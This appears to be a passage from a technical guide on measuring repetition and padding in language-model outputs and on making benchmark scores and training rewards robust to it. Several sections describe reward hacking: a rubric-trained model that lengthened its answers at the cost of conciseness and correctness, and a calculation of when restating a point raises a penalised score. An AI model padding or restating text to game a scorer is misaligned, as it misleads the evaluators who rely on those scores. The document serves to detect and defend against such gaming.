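The line "row, row, row your boat" has a rep-2 of 0.25, although nobody would call it padded. If a human-written reference is available, a scorer can use it to allow for repetition that belongs in the text.

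The REP score, which Malaviya and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by comparing n-gram counts in the output and the reference. Shirai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples*, extended it. For one size of n-gram, their version is

[Σ_s max(0, t(s) − r(s)) + Σ_w max(0, t(ww) − r(ww))] / [Σ_s t(s) + Σ_w t(ww)].

Here t and r are counts in the output and the reference, s is an n-gram, and ww is a word that occurs twice in a row. The first sum in the numerator includes only n-grams that occur at least twice in the output. The full score combines n-grams of two, three and four words.

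If both the output and the reference are "row, row, row your boat", the score is 0. If the output is "the cat sat" three times and the reference has it once, six of the eight bigrams are surplus (two each of "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the"), so the bigram score is 6/8, or 0.75.

The original REP score counted only n-grams that occur in the reference, so repeating an irrelevant phrase did not raise it. The extended version counts such phrases too. Neither version detects paraphrases, and both can penalise an output that is justifiably longer than the reference, because its names and common phrases occur more often.

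### ReDA and Repetition-Aware Performance

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, combine repetition and task performance in a single number. Their repetition detection algorithm, ReDA, works on characters:

1. It finds runs of five or more spaces, line breaks or punctuation marks, counts the characters and removes the runs.
2. It looks for any string of at least five characters that is followed by another copy of itself, with only spaces or punctuation in between.
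3. It adds up the length of the copies, leaving out the first occurrence of each string.

The repetition ratio, RR, is the number of repeated characters divided by the total. For "the cat sat" written three times, it is 24/35, or 0.69. Repetition-Aware Performance is then

RAP = P × (1 − RR)³,

where P is an ordinary score such as accuracy or F1. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about Panama's currency but repeats "United States Dollar" and ends in a row of dots. Its repetition ratio is 0.373, which lowers its score from 100% to 24.63%.

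ReDA detects loops, but not a sentence that recurs after a different sentence. A report that ends by repeating its opening paragraph word for word could therefore have a ReDA ratio of zero. Rep-n and the longest repeated run would both detect that copy. None of the three measures would detect a paraphrase.

RAP is meant to help developers choose the repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already produced. Strong penalties reduce repetition but can make answers worse. With Llama 3 8B on WebQSP, a set of factual questions, choosing the setting by RAP instead of F1 reduced the repetition ratio by 93.1% and F1 by 3.7%. On MS MARCO, another set of questions, repetition fell by 73.9% and performance by 3.7%.

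Those figures come from one model and one type of prompt. The cubic formula lowers the score by 14% when 5% of the text is repeated, and by 88% when half of it is. Huang and colleagues chose it from five formulas because it gave the largest reduction in repetition after subtracting the loss of performance. They chose to count a 1% reduction in repetition as worth a 1% loss of performance, which tends to favour a severe penalty, and the cubic formula is the most severe of the five.

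Their results also show why an average ratio isn't enough. One model repeated itself in only 3.8% of its answers, but the repeated text made up 91.5% of everything it wrote. Another repeated itself in 30% of its answers, but the repeated text made up only 1.3% of its output. *VideoSTF* (2026), which tests models that describe videos, therefore reports the share of outputs with any repeated n-gram separately from the average rep-n.

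### Finding paraphrased repetition

Verbatim checks can miss most restatements. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) searched 477,240 responses for ones that restated the question. A check based on shared 4-grams flagged 176 as near-verbatim repetitions, while an AI judge classified 477 as only paraphrasing the question. Both groups were tiny shares of the total, but there were almost three times as many paraphrases as near-verbatim repetitions.

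Sentence embeddings represent each sentence or claim as a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. A program calculates the cosine similarity of each pair and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.

*FACTors* (2025) used this method to find claims that several fact-checking organisations had reviewed. In a labelled sample of 1,000 pairs with similarities of at least 0.75, a threshold of 0.88 gave 95% precision, so about one in 20 accepted pairs was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many true duplicates this threshold missed. The sample covered the range of similarities evenly, but in the full dataset, pairs just above the threshold may be more common than near-identical ones, so precision there could be lower.

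Contradictory statements can also have similar vectors. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed". The paper's system groups claims by their embeddings, then requires **two-way entailment** before merging them, which means that if either claim is true, the other must be too. Without the entailment check, the share of merged pairs that really matched fell from 90% to 71%.

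Entailment classifiers make mistakes too. In *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022), a classifier was right 92% of the time when it judged one direction and 82% when it had to identify the relation in both. The two figures come from different test sets, but some drop is expected because an error in either direction can make the combined answer wrong. Newer classifiers may do better.

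Two-way entailment is also stricter than necessary for finding padding. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gave the year *The Origin of Species* came out. The average entailment score over both directions was 0.291 out of 1, because the longer answer's extra details don't follow from the shorter one.

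The order of claims matters when measuring padding. If an earlier claim entails a later one, the later one adds nothing, but if only the later claim entails the earlier one, it adds detail. A one-way check from earlier to later claims therefore suits this problem better than a two-way check. Core, the claim-selection method described earlier, does not take order into account.

A language model can judge whether two passages repeat each other, but its answers depend heavily on the instructions. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) tested three definitions of redundancy on the 15 most similar pairs of passages in a set of AI companions' self-descriptions. The model counted all 15 pairs as redundant when asked whether they shared an underlying theme, but only one when told to separate passages with different subject matter. With a compromise wording, it counted six.

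Two human coders also found these passages difficult to judge. On a sample of 100 pairs, their agreement had a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 58 pairs where the coders agreed, they supported 95% of the judge's "not redundant" verdicts but only 41% of its "redundant" verdicts.

Specific facts should be easier to compare than themes, and clear rules can settle some of the doubtful cases. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write reports from web searches, has a model mark two claims as duplicates if they state the same fact in different words or if one fully covers the other. Claims with different data or a different focus count as separate. Two statements of the same fact also count as separate if one comes from the text and the other from a table, so the rules would miss some repetition.

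### When repetition is not padding

Deliberate or necessary repetition raises rep-n. Songs have refrains, speakers repeat phrases for emphasis, and contracts keep using "the Tenant" because a synonym might seem to mean someone else. Computer code and algebra must repeat symbols.

Readers often disagree about when repetition becomes a fault. Burstein and Wolska, in *Toward Evaluation of Writing Style*, asked two expert graders to mark overused words in 296 student essays, but only where the repetition harmed the essay. Each grader found a problem in about a quarter of the essays, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.5. It rose to 0.88 in the 40 essays where both saw a problem, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about whether an essay was too repetitive rather than which words were responsible.

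Cleaning the text before counting n-grams prevents some false alarms. Zhang and colleagues convert everything to lower case and remove code blocks, LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) and formulas within sentences. But this would hide the repetition if a model got stuck on the same equation. Calculating the score with and without the removed material avoids this problem, and a large difference between the two scores shows where the repetition is.

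*Don't Repeat Yourself* includes prompts that call for structured formatting, necessary repetition or an exact copy, to check whether a method for stopping loops damages legitimate text. Similar prompts can test a repetition measure for false alarms. If the measure gives a correct copy of a contract clause the same score as a padded answer, someone should check its results by hand or compare them with results for ordinary documents of the same type.

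### Stock phrases shared across outputs

A model can also repeat itself from one answer to the next. If every summary opens with the same sentence, each can have a rep-n of zero even though the collection is repetitive.

*Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) measures repetition across summaries as the share of summaries that contain a run of at least four words also found in another summary. The table compares summaries written by people with those generated by BART, a summarisation model of the time.

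| Type of text | Human summaries | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 27% | 26% |
| BBC news | 60% | 85% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 69% | 96% |
| Medical trials | 88% | 100% |
| Scientific papers | 99% | 99% |

The human figures vary so much that no single threshold would work for every type of text. For scientific papers, the measure can't distinguish human writing from model writing. The number of summaries also affects the result, because a larger collection gives each phrase more chances to recur.

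Some of the shared phrases were clearly out of place. After training on scientific papers, BART wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a murder case. Each reader sees the phrase once, so this is poor writing but not padding by repetition. Self-BLEU and the compression ratio can measure repetition within one text, if applied to its parts, or across a whole collection. Joining many outputs before counting mixes the two kinds of repetition.

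### A practical order of checks

Checking every pair of claims for entailment is expensive, and verbatim copies don't require it. A sensible procedure starts with the cheap measures:

1. Make a cleaned copy of each text without code, formulas and required wording, and keep the original.
2. Calculate rep-4 and the longest repeated run for both versions. Compare rep-4 at equal length, using the end of each text as well as the beginning.
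3. Compare the results with human texts of the same type, and read the passages behind any unusually high score.
4. Remove verbatim copies, keeping the first occurrence, and split what remains into claims that make sense on their own.
5. Use embeddings to find similar pairs, with a threshold low enough to keep doubtful ones. This step should rule out most pairs.
6. For each remaining pair, check whether the earlier claim entails the later one. Have a person review some of the accepted pairs and some of the rejected ones.
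7. Report the amount of verbatim copying and the share of the remaining claims that earlier claims already entail as two separate figures, along with the length of the text.

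## How can a score be tested for this weakness, and which safeguard should be chosen?

An evaluator can test a score in an afternoon by padding existing outputs with repetition and checking whether their scores rise.

### Three alterations

About 50 outputs are enough to reveal a large effect. Some of them should be mediocre, because an average can't rise for a text that already has full marks. The evaluator makes three altered versions of each output, all twice as long as the original:

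1. Copy the whole text.
2. Copy only the best-scoring part, as many times as necessary. Scoring each sentence separately is usually enough to find it.
3. Restate that part in other words, as many times as necessary.

To see why one alteration isn't enough, suppose a text makes four claims and a source supports two of them. Each alteration adds four more claims.

| Text | Sum of supported claims | Average | One-to-one precision | Average without exact duplicates |
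|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole text copied | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four copies of one supported claim | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four paraphrases of that claim | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Copying the whole text raises the sum but leaves the average at 0.50, because it copies the unsupported claims along with the supported ones. Adding four copies of one supported claim raises both the sum and the average, which rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A test that only doubles the text would therefore miss the weakness in the average.

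Removing exact duplicates brings the score for the copied claim back to 0.50 but has no effect on the paraphrases. One-to-one precision falls to 0.25 under all three alterations, as long as the scorer recognises that the paraphrases state the same fact.

Which part of the text the evaluator copies also matters. The test by He and colleagues repeated only the end of each text, so it couldn't show whether BERTScore rewards copies of the best-matching words.

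An AI judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, so the evaluator should score the originals twice and check whether padding changes the scores by more than the difference between those runs. If the judge compares pairs, the evaluator can show it each padded text and its original in both orders. The useful results are the average change and the share of outputs whose scores rose.

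Someone should also read the restatements and check their length, because a model may add a fact or, as sometimes happened in Soumik's study, shorten the text.

If there is time, a fourth version can add the same amount of new, correct and relevant information. A score that also drops on this version is penalising length rather than repetition.

### Hard limits and length brackets

The simplest way to control length is a hard limit. The standard evaluation for DUC 2004 cut every summary to 75 characters before calculating ROUGE recall, which doesn't penalise extra words (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020, *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*).

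A limit restricts padding because each copy takes space that other content could have used, but the scorer still can't detect repetition. If the limit in the example were four claims, a writer could replace the two unsupported claims with copies of a supported one and raise the sum from 2 to 4.

A length limit can also lower the score of a better summary, because important facts after the cut earn no credit. Byte limits are also stricter for some languages than others. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, 75 bytes hold 75 unaccented English letters but only 25 Chinese characters.

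Researchers later replaced truncated recall with F1 for headline generation, expecting it to compare outputs of different lengths more fairly. Schumann and colleagues tested this with a baseline that copies the first words of a news article. The human-written headlines averaged about 8 words, but the baseline's F1 was highest at about 18 words, where it scored 4.2 ROUGE-1 points more than at 8 words.

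One recommended safeguard is to report average length and compare systems only within the same length bracket. Two earlier systems, whose headlines averaged about 15 words, scored 23.2 and 24.7 on ROUGE-1, beating the 8-word baseline's 21.4. But both scored lower than a baseline that copied the first half of the sentence, which also averaged about 15 words and scored 25.0.

Length brackets remove the advantage of being much longer than a competitor. They don't help when two outputs have the same length and half of one is repetition. They also can't be used to test whether an extra important fact justifies a longer headline, since a 15-word headline never competes against an 8-word one.

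Another option is to lower the scores of long outputs gradually. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had people count how many of a reference summary's facts appeared in each machine summary. They then multiplied the share by

e^(min(0, (1 − s/r)/α)),

where s and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and α controls the strength of the penalty. The multiplier is 1 for any summary no longer than the reference.

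The paper calls this a "redundancy penalty", but it depends only on length. A summary that repeats itself loses the same share of its score as an equally long one that adds useful facts. The researchers set α so that the adjusted scores no longer correlated with length. That choice makes sense only if longer summaries aren't better on average.

### Length-adjusted win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The judge tended to prefer longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

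They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh((l_m − l_b)/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets represent quality, length and the instruction:

- θ_m − θ_b is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- l_m and l_b are the lengths of the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones.
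- γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

To adjust the win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

Suppose the quality term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

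After the adjustment, asking for longer answers changed AlpacaEval scores much less. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. The adjusted rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

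Even after adjustment, Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), another model's adjusted rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to write. Part of these differences may be deserved, because a very short answer can omit useful information. That paper recommends putting a length limit in the instruction so that the expected length is clear.

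The regression includes length but no measure of repetition. If a model replaces its last paragraph with an equally long restatement of its first, the length term doesn't change. If the judge then picks that response more often, the regression attributes the extra wins to quality.

The method can also penalise better answers. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the regression may attribute those wins to length and remove them. It can unfairly favour short answers too, by attributing their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

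*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model writes both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the data can't be used to estimate how it would do at equal length.

### What benchmarks did about length in 2026

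Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has used a similar adjustment by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Its "style control" adds four features to the model that turns votes into ratings: answer length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. If two answers have lengths f_A and f_B, the length feature is

(f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B),

which Arena then standardises. An answer twice as long as its rival therefore has a value of 1/3 before standardising, whether the extra half is new information or a copy. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses the same approach for votes from the French arena Compar:IA.

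Arena's published length coefficient from 2024 is 0.249, which means that an increase of one standard deviation in the length feature raises the odds of winning by about 28%. *RSI Arena* estimated coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 in two rounds of its own voting, equivalent to increases of 18% and 48% in the odds, although the first estimate was compatible with no effect. This uncertainty is a reason to re-estimate the coefficient for each new set of votes instead of borrowing one.

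HealthBench, which grades medical answers against a rubric, subtracts points for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the rule, which amounts to

adjusted score = raw score − p(L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the length in characters and p depends on the version of the benchmark. It is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' work. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The models' prompts don't mention the penalty.

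| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score of the eight models in the system card. OpenAI says longer answers may contain valuable information but also have more chances to satisfy the rubric. The formula doesn't show which explanation applies to GPT-5.1. A 500-character safety warning that earns 2 points would still lower an answer's adjusted score by about 1 point, however useful it was.

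Padding can still help under this rule. A 100-character restatement lowers a HealthBench score by 0.6 points. If the grader missed a statement worth 5 points, restating it raises the expected score when the grader has more than a 12% chance of detecting it the second time. On HealthBench Professional, the threshold is 6%.

Other groups have adopted the rule. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies the HealthBench Professional adjustment before averaging each model's 4,200 grades.

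Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured how scores on their own benchmark changed with answer length. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 medical questions. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. The prompts also changed what the answers said, so this figure combines the effects of length and content.

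Zhao and colleagues then used this rate to adjust the scores of all ten models. The ranking didn't change on questions based on real laboratory reports, but on the standardised cases Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3. They present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis because they estimated the rate from only two models. Readers can see both rankings and judge how much length matters.

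### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares length control with the safeguards from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Credit for more verbatim copies than the reference contains | Paraphrases, and common words that a long reference repeats often | Very little computation, but it needs a reference |
| One-to-one matching | Credit for a second item about the same target, even if reworded | Paraphrases that the matcher assigns to the wrong target | A complete list of targets, and a harsh penalty for accidental duplicates |
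| Removing duplicates | Extra credit for copies, without treating them as errors | Paraphrases, unless the check compares meanings | Many comparisons if it does, and some wrongly merged claims |
| Length control | Some or all of the reward for extra length | Copies that replace other content | Lower scores for some longer answers that are better |
| Explicit repetition penalty | Whatever kind of repetition it measures | Usually paraphrases | Possible loss of accuracy, as in the HAPO experiment |
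| Separate repetition figure | Nothing directly, but it shows readers which scores to doubt | Usually paraphrases | Little, though the ranking stays the same |
| Human review of flagged outputs | Padding that the flag catches, including paraphrases | Anything the flag misses | Reviewers' time |

Human review can take a lot of time and money. To collect 22,000 judgments, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues did more than 150 hours of annotation themselves and also paid crowd workers. They also found that people's general preferences among summaries correlated strongly with length. Reviewers should therefore mark which sentences repeat earlier ones instead of rating the whole text.

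### Safeguards for a one-off benchmark

For a one-off benchmark, the scoring rule should credit each fact only once. One-to-one matching is the best choice if there is a complete list of correct items. If there isn't, as with open-ended biographies, the scorer should remove duplicates, including paraphrases, before calculating precision or counting claims.

A rubric should also list each point only once. The physicians who wrote the rubrics for Zhao and colleagues merged or split overlapping criteria.

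Checking for paraphrases is practical when each output needs scoring only once. A text with 30 claims has 435 pairs to check if the scorer tests only whether an earlier claim entails a later one. For 1,000 texts that makes 435,000 checks, and a fast similarity filter can remove most of them.

The benchmark should publish average length and a repetition figure next to the main score. A length-adjusted score is useful as an extra column, but using it alone could hide real improvements in completeness. People can then review the most repetitive outputs and a random sample of the others, which gives some idea of what the repetition figure misses.

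Developers may soon start choosing or training models by their scores on a public leaderboard, even if it began as a one-off benchmark. It then needs the same precautions as a training reward.

### Safeguards for a score used in training

A training reward has to take little compute because it is calculated for every answer. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt produces 512,000 answers. If each answer contained 30 claims, checking every pair of claims within each answer would take about 223 million comparisons. Meaning-based checks can therefore usually be run only on a sample, or on answers flagged by a test that takes less compute.

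A score used in training also has to withstand a model that is constantly being pushed to raise it. The first step is to make sure copies don't earn credit, for example by clipping or by marking each criterion only once. A penalty on long verbatim repeats can then discourage loops. The penalty should apply to the repeated tokens, as in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues, and developers should compare accuracy with and without it.

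Giving credit only once doesn't penalize extra text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rubrics with yes-or-no criteria. In a sample of these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content.

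Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. The model used for grading during training agreed with a panel of stronger models on about 92% of criteria, but more accurate grading couldn't compensate for what the rubrics left out.

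The longer answers also contained more claims, so repetition was not the only cause. The result still supports giving substantial weight to a criterion such as "doesn't restate earlier points" and checking progress with a judge that doesn't use the rubric.

The type of reward can affect length too. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. When GPT-5 was the only judge, average output length grew by 33% for one model and 37% for the other. It fell by 7% for both when a system chose a suitable reward for each task, including automatic checks of answers and code, which give no extra reward for restating a result.

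Developers should repeat the three-alteration test during training, using the model's latest outputs, because a reward that passes at the start may fail once the model has learned a form of restatement that the first test didn't include. At each checkpoint, they can also run the slower paraphrase check on a few hundred answers and have people read some of them. If the reward and the share of restated claims are rising together, they should find out whether the restatements are raising the reward before continuing the run.
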